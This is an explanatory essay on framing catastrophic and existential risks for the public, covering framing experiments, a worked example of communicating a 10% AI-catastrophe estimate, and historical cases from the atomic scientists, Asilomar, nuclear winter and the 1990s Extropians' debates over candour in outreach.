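# Framing catastrophic and existential risks for public audiences

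## What choices does a communicator of catastrophic risk face?

Some technologies could kill a very large number of people, by accident or through deliberate use, and a few might end the human species. This idea first reached a wide audience after 1945, because of nuclear weapons. Scientists and campaigners have since issued similar warnings about engineered viruses, nanotechnology (building machines and materials at the molecular scale) and artificial intelligence. Other experts have told the public that the danger is small or far off. Communicators on both sides must decide how alarming to be, what to put first, what to leave out and whom to address. Psychologists and political scientists have tested some of these decisions in experiments, but the people involved still disagree about others.

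### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity as a whole would survive. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted risks in *Existential Risks* (2002) by how many people they would affect and how badly each person would suffer. He called global harms "endurable" if humanity could recover from or cope with them, and he included even a world war fought with conventional weapons. He called harms "terminal" if they would wipe humanity out or permanently cripple it. Humanity would be crippled if people went on living but could never again build anything better, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow.

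One choice is whether to discuss extinction separately from catastrophes that leave survivors. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater, because extinction also removes every generation that would have followed. A speaker who shares Parfit's view will want to talk about extinction in particular, but listeners who don't share it may wonder why the speaker keeps emphasizing the last 1%.

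People use the terms "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" loosely, which can mislead audiences. A common definition of global catastrophic risk, given in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), is the death of a significant fraction of all humans or a comparable loss of well-being. A 2022 act of the US Congress, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, reserved "existential risk" for human extinction. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" from an AI model at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Two experts warning of a "catastrophe" could therefore mean death tolls that differ by a factor of a million.

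A communicator who gives a probability of existential catastrophe has to choose whether to say whose estimate it is. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and added that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so a figure of 10% is someone's degree of belief.

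### Two kinds of framing

Framing means choosing which true or arguable aspects of a subject to emphasize and which words to use. Researchers use the term for two different practices.

Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words. The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22%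 of this group took the certain option, although it was the same one the first group had been offered, with 200 people saved and 400 dead.

Tversky and Kahneman explain these choices by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people take the certain option. Losing 400 for certain feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so people gamble.

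In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) also counts changing the unit as equivalence framing, as when 100 families a day losing their homes becomes 36,500 a year. But Brugman notes that listeners can still learn different things from logically equivalent wordings. A politician who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, probably likes the policy, so listeners who respond to the wording aren't necessarily being foolish.

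Emphasis framing changes which facts are prominent. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, who is to blame or what to do. In one of Entman's examples, most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. Entman thought omissions could matter as much as inclusions, since an audience that never hears of a remedy is unlikely to think of it on its own.

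Most public argument uses emphasis frames, and so does most of the research. Brugman estimates that they make up roughly nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments. Their effects are harder to interpret, because the two audiences have read different facts and may have good reason to reach different conclusions. Neither sort of framing works on everyone. In their review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) call linguistic framing powerful but its effects avoidable, since people can reframe an issue for themselves.

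### One estimate, four messages

Suppose a panel of experts judges that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI within the next 30 years. (Thirty years is also the span that Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, took for a US government assessment of global catastrophic risk.) A communicator could pass the estimate on in any of these ways:

- Alarming: "There is a one in ten chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within 30 years."
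- Reassuring: "There is a nine in ten chance that we will get through the next 30 years without an AI catastrophe."
- Hopeful: "There is a one in ten chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years. If governments require safety testing now, we can avoid it and keep the new medicines that AI will bring."
- Concrete harm: "An AI system could shut down the power grid in January. Your local hospital has fuel for three days."

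The alarming and reassuring messages are both accurate and contain the same information, because a 10% chance of catastrophe over 30 years means a 90% chance of none. A yearly figure would sound milder still. If the danger is the same every year, solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.9 gives a risk p of about 0.35% a year, or one in 285. A panel that expected AI to grow more dangerous would reject that figure.

Real warnings and reassurances usually change the content of an estimate as well as its wording. "AI could kill billions in your children's lifetime" drops the probability, since "could" is as true at one in a million as at one in ten, and adds a death toll that the panel never gave. "AI will almost certainly be fine" overstates a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and adds a claim that things will go well, which avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee.

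The hopeful message keeps the 10% figure and adds two claims, that safety testing would work and that AI will yield new medicines. Both may be true, but the panel did not assess either one. Someone who doubts that safety testing would work can accept the 10% figure and still reject the message.

The concrete message departs furthest, because it drops the number and describes one route to disaster in place of all of them. A winter blackout, if it is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, can't be more likely than the whole class of catastrophes, so its probability is at most 10% and presumably far less. It may still feel more likely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. Detail can also backfire. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalised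 AI-written stories about policy risks, includes the warning that more specific stories are not always more credible, and that a personal story can draw attention away from the political question behind it.

Some communicators go further and discuss a different harm. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners who want AI regulation talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Such a message can be accurate about jobs, but readers it convinces learn nothing about the panel's 10%.

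### What the message is for

The best choice depends on the communicator's aim. A communicator may want to inform people so that their beliefs fit the evidence, raise concern, win support for a policy, or recruit members, workers and donors.

The goals of informing people and worrying them can conflict. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on AI. Before the talk, respondents' median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI was 50%. A speaker who believed the risk was 10% and convinced the audience of that would have informed them, in the speaker's own view, but left most of them less worried.

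Wording that reliably raises concern about a problem may not raise support for a solution. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, the political scientists Sahn, Stoker and Lerman ran experiments with a representative sample of US adults on four issues, including drinking water and access to hospitals. Some respondents read about a problem, described either as the share of people who had a bad outcome or as the share who had a good one. The negative wording made them more worried and angry, and more likely to call the problem serious and want the government to attend to it. Other respondents read about a remedy, described as either reducing bad outcomes or increasing good ones, and the wording made no difference to their support. Because the two groups read different material, the result doesn't mean that worried people refuse to back policies.

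A communicator may have to choose between recruiting a few committed people and winning broad support. A small organisation may need only a few dozen people willing to change careers or give away a good part of their income, while a bill in a legislature may need millions of mildly favourable voters. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that early warnings of mortal danger drew in the people who now make up the AI safety community, and that those people are unusual in being able to hear such warnings and stay effective. They offer this partly as a question for further research, but if they are right, a message that is excellent at finding recruits can still fail to move most other people. Conversely, a campaign about jobs might fill a petition with people who have no interest in preventing extinction.

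### How a framing experiment works

If worry rises after a campaign, the cause may be the campaign, or it may be a film or a war. To isolate the effect of a text, experimenters recruit, say, 2,000 people and randomly assign them to groups that read different texts. A control group reads nothing, or something unrelated. With that many people, the groups will be much alike in age, politics and prior fears, and in traits nobody measured. Everyone then answers the same questions, and any difference between the groups too large to be luck comes from the text.

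In the Harvard survey, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% over the event. But attendees had chosen to come, and the survey had no comparison group of similar people who heard a talk on another topic.

The lack of a control group limits even good randomised studies. Tversky and Kahneman compared two wordings only with each other, so their result shows that wording shifts choices, but not which wording pulled people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. Trippenbach and colleagues repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages from a pool of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. The resulting ranking would have a first and a last place whether all 18 messages worked or none did, so it can't show whether a particular message works.

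An experiment may find no effect because it was too weak to detect one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a check for this. Participants answered a survey, read a packet of texts about AI and answered again. The main packets varied in how human they made AI sound. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale dangers to test whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all.

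Much also depends on the outcome measures, meaning the questions or actions that researchers record. Giving money or writing to a legislator takes more commitment than rating one's concern on a scale, and is closer to what most campaigners want. Answers given five minutes after reading are also weak evidence of what people will think a month later.

Since experiments use different scales, researchers often convert their results to a standardised effect size, d:

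d = (average in the message group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose concern runs from 0 to 100, the control group averages 50, the message group averages 55 and the standard deviation is 25. Then d is the 5-point difference divided by 25, or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, the average reader of the message is more concerned than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

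Small samples give imprecise estimates of effect size. With 100 people in each group, a measured d of 0.2 is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5. With 1,000 in each, the range narrows to roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Because d compares averages, it can also be near zero when a message has opposite effects on different readers, such as frightening half of them and irritating the rest.

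### Persuasion and trust, recruitment and candour

A ten-minute experiment can't capture everything a communicator has at stake. If the panel's 10% estimate is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that the 30 years will pass without a catastrophe, and people who remember the warning may then conclude that the experts raised a false alarm. A more alarming message may achieve more at the time but do more damage to the experts' credibility later. Communicators who gave reassurance will look right if no catastrophe happens, but if one does, they will have helped to leave people unprepared. This problem is most acute for fear appeals, which are messages meant to persuade by arousing fear, but reassuring messages also put the speaker's credibility at risk.

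The other tension is between recruiting supporters and being candid about one's beliefs, including those likely to put an audience off. The people who care most about existential risk have often held other beliefs that outsiders find bizarre, as members of the futurist mailing lists of the 1990s and 2000s knew well. Leaving those beliefs out may attract supporters who would otherwise have been put off, but they may join under a misunderstanding, and the omission may give critics something to expose. A communicator who discloses everything avoids that charge but may end up with a much smaller audience, which is a serious drawback if the danger is real and there is little time to deal with it.

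## How did scientists warn about earlier dangerous technologies?

Physicists campaigned over the atomic bomb in 1945, biologists called a halt to some genetic experiments in 1974, and a group of atmospheric scientists announced in 1983 that a nuclear war could freeze the continents. These scientists knew their subjects better than almost anyone, and they had to decide how much fear to arouse and what to ask for. People warning about later technologies have looked back to them. For example, the computer scientist Bill Joy recalled the atomic physicists in a 2000 essay on nanotechnology and other new dangers.

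### The atomic scientists, 1945–47

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb began campaigning soon after its use on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. They expected the American monopoly to be short, knew of no defence, and concluded that only international control of atomic energy could prevent an arms race. That November, 515 scientists who had done wartime research at Harvard and MIT issued a statement to "alert the American people and government to the terrible consequences" of such a race, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (1945). They did not try to draw up a plan for international control.

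Local groups of atomic scientists soon had a national headquarters in Washington. The founders of the Federation of American Scientists wanted to educate the public and secure a law that would put atomic energy under civilian control and encourage international cooperation. Their first formal publication was *One World or None* (1946), a one-dollar paperback that sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation (2007). Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed, and Nobel laureates wrote about half of the essays, according to the online magazine Inkstick. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described the same destruction in Manhattan so that American readers could picture it. Atomic scientists also sponsored a nine-minute animated film of the same name, which showed what a bomb would do to the United States and presented world control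 as the only defence (National Film Preservation Foundation, *One World or None (1946)*).

Some atomic scientists deliberately tried to frighten the public. Harold Urey, a Nobel-winning chemist who had worked on separating uranium for the bomb, told readers of *Collier's* in January 1946 that he was a frightened man and was writing to frighten them. The title *One World or None* presented two outcomes, unity or destruction, and left out a third that many Americans would come to prefer, in which the United States kept its bombs and its lead over other countries.

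In surveys from the summer of 1946, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, and they almost universally stressed its destructiveness (Eberhart, 1947, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of the unworried said this was because the bomb posed no threat. Most said there was no use worrying about something they couldn't help, that they were too busy, or that it was somebody else's job. One respondent knew that the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it".

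These people had already accepted what the scientists said about the bomb's power, but an individual citizen could not bring atomic energy under international control. So they lacked what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that a recommended action works and that one can take it.

The public was less receptive to the scientists' remedy, United Nations control of the bomb, than to their warning. A third of the public couldn't say even roughly what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them thought the proposal meant handing the secret to foreign countries. Most opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries could build a bomb fairly soon, but many didn't see that this was relevant. Some found the bomb's power reassuring because they thought no government would dare start a war. Eberhart warned that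 people might not become more concerned if they were simply told again that other countries could build the bomb and that no defence existed. Cottrell and Eberhart later published a book-length treatment, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (1948). The survey can't show what the scientists' campaign achieved, since nobody questioned a similar public that had missed it.

The historian Paul Boyer argues in *By the bomb's early light* that the fear scientists had stirred up about the atomic bomb ended up serving rearmament. A frightened public could conclude that the United States should share control of the bomb, or that it should build more bombs than anyone else. In Boyer's account, once relations with Moscow broke down, the fear helped Americans accept nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism.

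Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, which was half of what the Federation wanted from legislation. The United States presented a plan for international control to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, Michael Krepon's history of arms control, recounts that most experts had expected Soviet physicists to need four or five years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, and Vannevar Bush, a senior overseer of wartime research, had estimated about twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, another wave of fear followed, and the United States went on to develop the hydrogen bomb.

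That sequence fits Boyer's account, but distrust of the Soviet Union could be a simpler explanation. Eberhart found that this distrust was very widespread in 1946, and many Americans might have backed rearmament even without the physicists' warnings. Fear of the bomb was plausibly compatible with building more bombs, but it is much harder to establish whether the scientists' campaign caused any of the build-up.

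### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Biologists in the 1970s made a narrower appeal to each other. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The signatories acknowledged that the risks were potential and that nobody had demonstrated any.

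Biologists treated the risks of recombinant DNA as a safety problem for specialists. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater. The precautions included special laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Unlike the physicists of 1945, the biologists could largely carry out their proposals themselves. The organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, which made agreement easier but later drew criticism. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded.

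Some outsiders concluded that if the experts were worried enough to stop, the danger had to be serious, and that people who wanted to restart their own experiments might not be the best judges of when it had passed. When Harvard planned a laboratory for the work in 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, and the city council suspended the riskier experiments. After studying the question for several months, a panel of local citizens recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the city agreed in early 1977. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the field, but none became law.

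The participants later disagreed over whether they had overstated the danger. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret signing the 1974 letter, believing that the signatories had frightened the public and burdened research over hazards for which they had no evidence. Stanley Cohen, another signatory, complained in 1977 that people were treating speculation as fact. Berg continued to defend the pause, and wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that it had helped win the public's trust. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who had not signed the letter, thought the precautions were too weak.

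No epidemic followed, though the precautions might have prevented one. But the National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules within a few years, and decades of routine work under light precautions have produced no known outbreak, so the hazards of ordinary experiments were almost certainly smaller than many people feared in 1974. This doesn't mean Berg's group misled anyone, because they had said they didn't know how large the hazards were. Eminent scientists had admitted ignorance and asked for work to stop, and that was quite alarming by itself.

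### Nuclear winter

Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer and famous television presenter, warned the public about nuclear winter before specialists could read the research paper. On 30 October 1983 he published an article in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, under the cover line "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* says more than 10 million Americans received it, while Brian Martin, a social scientist who studied the controversy in 1988, gives a circulation of 30 million. A scientific conference opened in Washington the next day, Halloween. According to The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, Sagan began by telling a ghost story, then said that unfortunately it was not just a story. The research paper, by Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, appeared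 in *Science* in December and became known by their initials as TTAPS.

Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, traced the idea to a dust storm on Mars, when a spacecraft measured the darkened surface growing colder. On Earth, nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the smoke would rise, spread and absorb sunlight, warming the upper air and leaving the ground dark and cold. In the group's main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures away from the coasts fell to −25°C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Crops would fail and most survivors would starve. Sagan saw "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". A war of only 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, could bring cold and darkness almost as severe.

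Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that the calculations might have missed something and that the effects might prove milder. But he thought it more likely that scientists were still missing further harms, since they had already underestimated fallout and overlooked damage to the ozone layer. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) granted that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims, and called for cutting the world's arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. The two superpowers had close to 50,000 warheads. Sagan estimated that level at 500 to 2,000 warheads, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024).

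The case for a low threshold relied on the 100-megaton scenario, which was easy to misread. Martin points out that it assumed 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities, each of just the right size. A 100-megaton war against realistic military targets would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. The claim about extinction also had little support. It came from a companion paper on biology by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others, who raised it only in their summary and conclusion. Martin objects that they never considered a place like Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power, a small population and many sheep.

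Martin's explanation allows that both sides acted in good faith. The TTAPS scientists and Ehrlich's group believed their job was to show governments that the worst could happen. Their critics wanted to identify the most likely outcome, with firm proof, before anyone changed policy. I expect competent scientists with these different aims to choose different scenarios from the same uncertain data, and a reader of *Parade* could not easily tell which aim had shaped the article.

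The TTAPS model of nuclear winter had only one dimension, height, so it could not represent winds carrying warmth from the oceans over the land. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, drew on three-dimensional modelling and judged the original apocalyptic conclusions very improbable. They came to prefer the term "nuclear autumn", though they did not accept that they had refuted the basic idea. Even a short cold spell in the growing season can ruin a harvest. According to *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), published estimates of the smoke allowed for either fairly minor or massive effects on the climate, which helps to explain why experts could disagree so widely.

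Other critics attacked the scientists' conduct. In *Nuclear winter*, a commentary in *Nature*, the MIT meteorologist Emanuel (1986) called the research literature "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He objected that researchers had failed to quantify large uncertainties and that results had reached popular publications before peer review. Seitz (1986) began *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, an attack in the *Wall Street Journal*, by quoting Sagan's own sentence about higher standards of evidence. In a longer version, Seitz accused the group of building a model to get the answer the peace movement wanted.

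The TTAPS scientists replied that their work had passed peer review and that other studies had confirmed it. They had also presented the findings to almost 100 scientists at a meeting in April 1983. Turco then dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant dabbling in atmospheric physics, which Martin found at least partly wrong. Sagan (1996), in *The Demon-Haunted World*, called much of the debate "politically driven" by people whose nuclear strategy would have been suicidal if the theory was right.

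Emanuel had the stronger argument about procedure. A meeting of 100 scientists is a serious check, but most researchers could not examine the paper until almost two months after millions of people had read its conclusions. But the order of publication has no bearing on whether smoke would cool the planet, and Sagan was right that defenders of the existing strategy had their own reasons to play down the danger. Browne (1990) reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* that the five TTAPS scientists had lowered their own estimates by 1990.

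Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Pentagon to report on it. The Pentagon replied in 1985 that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence. President Reagan cited it in support of missile defence. Soviet officials cited it as a reason for Washington to accept their arms control proposals, and the Australian government used it to defend the country's alliance with the United States. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the idea had much effect on arms reductions. As with the atomic bomb in the 1940s, people could accept the danger and still support the policy they already favoured.

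### Where the science of nuclear winter stands

Research on the climate effects of nuclear war largely stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found global cooling of about 1.25°C that lasted for years and a 10% fall in rain and snow. The same group also modelled the amounts of smoke that a large war between the United States and Russia could produce, and found cooling of 7 to 8°C.

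In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. An earlier team had simulated the same war with the same climate model and found substantial cooling. The two teams differed over how high the smoke would rise. Rain soon removes smoke from the lower atmosphere, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. University scientists objected that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation was not typical of fires in densely populated cities. A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, then found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier team had.

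The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not resolve the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own. It found major uncertainties at every step from the choice of targets to the effect on harvests, and it recommended that US agencies organise systematic comparisons between models. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. The committee's scenario for a large war used 2,000 warheads.

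According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but disagree about whether the soot would get there. Ross also argues that this disagreement follows where scientists work, with those at universities on one side and those at weapons laboratories on the other. That is a good reason to scrutinize the reassuring studies as well as the alarming ones, although the Livermore result doesn't fit the pattern neatly. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

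Sagan's central claim, that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet, is still scientifically plausible. The sharp threshold and the suggestion that a 100-megaton war would be almost as bad as one fifty times larger have held up less well.

### Did the alarm work?

Historical cases are better at ruling out simple generalisations than at establishing them. The 1946 survey shows that people can know about a terrible danger without worrying about it. The biologists' moratorium shows that a warning can change behaviour quickly when its recipients control the dangerous activity. But nobody can test how the public would have responded to calmer physicists in 1946. Historians also remember these warnings partly because they attracted attention, so a fair test would have to include warnings that everyone ignored.

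Martin describes an earlier warning about nuclear war that drew comparatively little press interest. In the mid-1970s scientists concluded that a full-scale nuclear war could devastate the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and the US National Academy of Sciences published a study of the long-term effects of nuclear weapons in 1975. Nuclear winter, by contrast, made headlines around the world in 1983. Sagan was a television star, and he and his colleagues had put tens of thousands of dollars into promoting their warning, while the ozone researchers had mounted no comparable campaign. But the peace movement was also much stronger in 1983 than in 1975, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the way scientists delivered the warning and how much from the political climate.

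## How did the Extropians of the 1990s present a radical future to outsiders?

Unlike the physicists and astronomers who warned about nuclear war, the Extropians didn't have reputations that would get them a hearing, and their message was mostly cheerful. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and they hoped to stop ageing, become more intelligent and settle space. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from England to California, launched the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. On the Extropians' e-mail list, which started in 1991, subscribers discussed nanotechnology, machine intelligence, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later doctors can revive them) and uploading (transferring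 a mind to a computer). According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More and three other veterans of the list recently met online to debate the future of AI.

In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) found that the movement had about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people on the list, and that the Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment. The story's introduction called the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". The story opened with a man named Jay Prime Positive describing the several bodies he would like to have after uploading. But McClellan also wrote that More argued for wild ideas so calmly that you found yourself drawn in.

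*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) included "practical optimism" among the Extropians' formal principles. This meant rejecting gloom and defeatism, acknowledging problems without letting them dominate, and inspiring others to do the same. The document also favoured developing powerful technologies carefully. This combination comes close to a hopeful framing, which admits a danger but stresses the good outcome that action could secure. However, the passage on optimism names no particular danger, so readers could not tell from it whether More was worried about human extinction or something much less severe.

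The members McClellan met in Los Angeles talked about starting a cable news programme that would skip the usual disasters and report newly discovered genes and faster computer chips. The idea reminded McClellan of Soviet bulletins on tractor production. In the same article, More complained that environmental activists often exaggerated doom on purpose. A news programme that deliberately left out bad news would also have misled people, by making the world seem better than it was.

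Most of the evidence about how Extropians dealt with outsiders comes from their own e-mails. These were posts by individuals, often written hastily within hours of the message they answered, and they were not official policy, even when the Institute's president wrote them. They also do not show whether any approach brought in more recruits. The Institute's official material was a little different. Its membership leaflet, which More posted to the list in June 1998, began with longer lives, sharper minds and better communities, and mentioned artificial wombs and machine intelligence only further down. It also gave the address of a public archive where anyone could read what subscribers had written.

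### The "public image" thread

In June 1997 the Extropians were worrying about being seen as a cult. Bartley Troyan (1997) posted an entry from *alt.culture*, a guide to popular culture, that described them as a "mini-cult" of fewer than 500 members. Someone else told More that the Institute's logo and website looked a bit cultish, and More asked whether others agreed. In *Extropian Image* (YakWax, 1997), a subscriber who signed as Wax replied that big computer-generated logos on black backgrounds did look like science fiction.

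The main discussion began when Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student, told the list that the Swedish transhumanist association Aleph had met to plan its dealings with the media. Its members wanted Aleph to be known as responsible, serious, international, tolerant and slightly cutting-edge. They planned to tone down smart drugs, ultra-advanced technology and "grandiose visions" of a posthuman future when speaking to outsiders. They hoped this would avoid scaring people away and show that transhumanism was a practical way to live.

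In his reply, *Re: Extropian public image* (1997), More asked how this could work. If Aleph gave outsiders the mild version, they would then look at its website and find the wild ideas. If it made a second website for them, a quick search would lead them to the first. More had no solution and asked the list for suggestions, because he had the same difficulty with a book he was writing. He wanted an ordinary intelligent reader to find the ideas reasonable, but he didn't want to tone them down.

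Sandberg (1997) answered that there was no point in presenting two images, and that it would be "actually a bit dishonest". He compared it to Scientology, which he said began as self-help training and then turned into a religion. But he still thought the order of ideas mattered a great deal. People who first heard of transhumanism as a few simple tricks for becoming healthier or smarter might want to know more, he argued, but if they first heard that someone planned to upload himself into a computer and colonise the universe, they would treat it as a conversation piece at best.

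Another subscriber, Len Flatley, thought that anyone with a revolutionary idea would make enemies, and could avoid this only by softening the idea or keeping quiet. Sandberg told Flatley that softening was the wrong approach. He preferred to introduce transhumanism gradually. People can accept eating differently to stay healthy, or using software assistants to get more done. Someone who has accepted several such ideas may find it natural to plan for a much longer life, and then to consider larger changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another subscriber, later ranked futurist ideas on a scale of "future shock levels", also assuming that people can take in only so much at once.

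Sandberg wanted to reach people who were or would become transhumanists, people who thought transhumanism was good, and people who disagreed with it but accepted it as a legitimate view. He thought it most important to enlarge the third group, because without it everyone would dismiss transhumanists as a lunatic fringe. His model was environmentalism, which had few activists and many passive supporters, while almost everyone agreed that its issues mattered. This goal was more modest than persuading everyone, and probably more realistic for a few hundred people.

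He also wrote, as encouragement, that a radical idea first strikes people as crazy, then scares and angers them, and then suddenly becomes mainstream. He counted transhumanism's move from crazy to scary as progress. Some ideas have followed this path, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to any particular one. Cryonics had been around since 1962 and was still on the fringe. Eugenics went the other way. Many governments adopted it in the early twentieth century, but almost everybody now condemns it. Campaigners who believe the theory also risk mistaking anger at a bad idea for a sign of success.

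The next day, YakWax (1997) suggested instead that transhumanists should first teach people how to think about the future, then present radical ideas for discussion. Rather than telling people "this is how it's going to be," they should tell them that it will be how they want it to be. That is fair to say about taking smart drugs, but it would be false reassurance about an engineered plague, which could kill people who wanted nothing to do with it.

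### Gradual introduction and concealment

A year later, Sandberg (1998) explained the method more fully in *The image of transhumanism*. He admitted that most people didn't take transhumanism seriously, and argued that they were reasoning correctly. Someone who has seen no evidence for cryonics and meets a believer in it has two possible explanations. Either the believer is right about many surprising things or has read too much science fiction. The second explanation is simpler, so the listener should prefer it until better evidence turns up.

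Sandberg advised transhumanists to bring evidence, stay calm and start with a single interesting idea, such as wearable computers. He urged care with words like "immortality", which provoke an emotional reaction before listeners have had time to think. Ideally, transhumanists would let listeners work out for themselves how the modest ideas fit together. Listeners would then arrive at implications they would never have believed from someone else. Sandberg added that he did not want self-censorship.

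Greg Burch (1998), a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, replied that he had been trying something similar. Nine or ten times in the previous couple of months, he had opened a chatroom called "Transhuman Science" on America Online, next to the rooms for religion and New Age beliefs. When visitors asked what it was about, he told them that transhumanists advocate using technology to overcome our biological limits. He started with curing disease and moved on to enhancing healthy people only once there was some agreement. He never used the word "cyborg" before a visitor did, but if one brought it up, he accepted the word and talked about artificial knees and eyeglasses.

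About 75 or 80 people came. Burch reported that in each session one or two people found the ideas compelling by the end, one or two remained firmly opposed, and most left with at least a positive view. This is the closest thing to a test in these discussions, but it is weak evidence because Burch judged the visitors' opinions himself, from what they typed. As in the Harvard survey, the visitors had also chosen to come, and there was no comparison group.

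Burch said he avoided talking in the chatroom about, among other things, wanting to get rid of the government, overhaul the human genome right away, or turn ourselves into synthetic brains the size of large planets. But he posted links to the transhumanist and Extropian websites, where visitors could read about the bigger ambitions.

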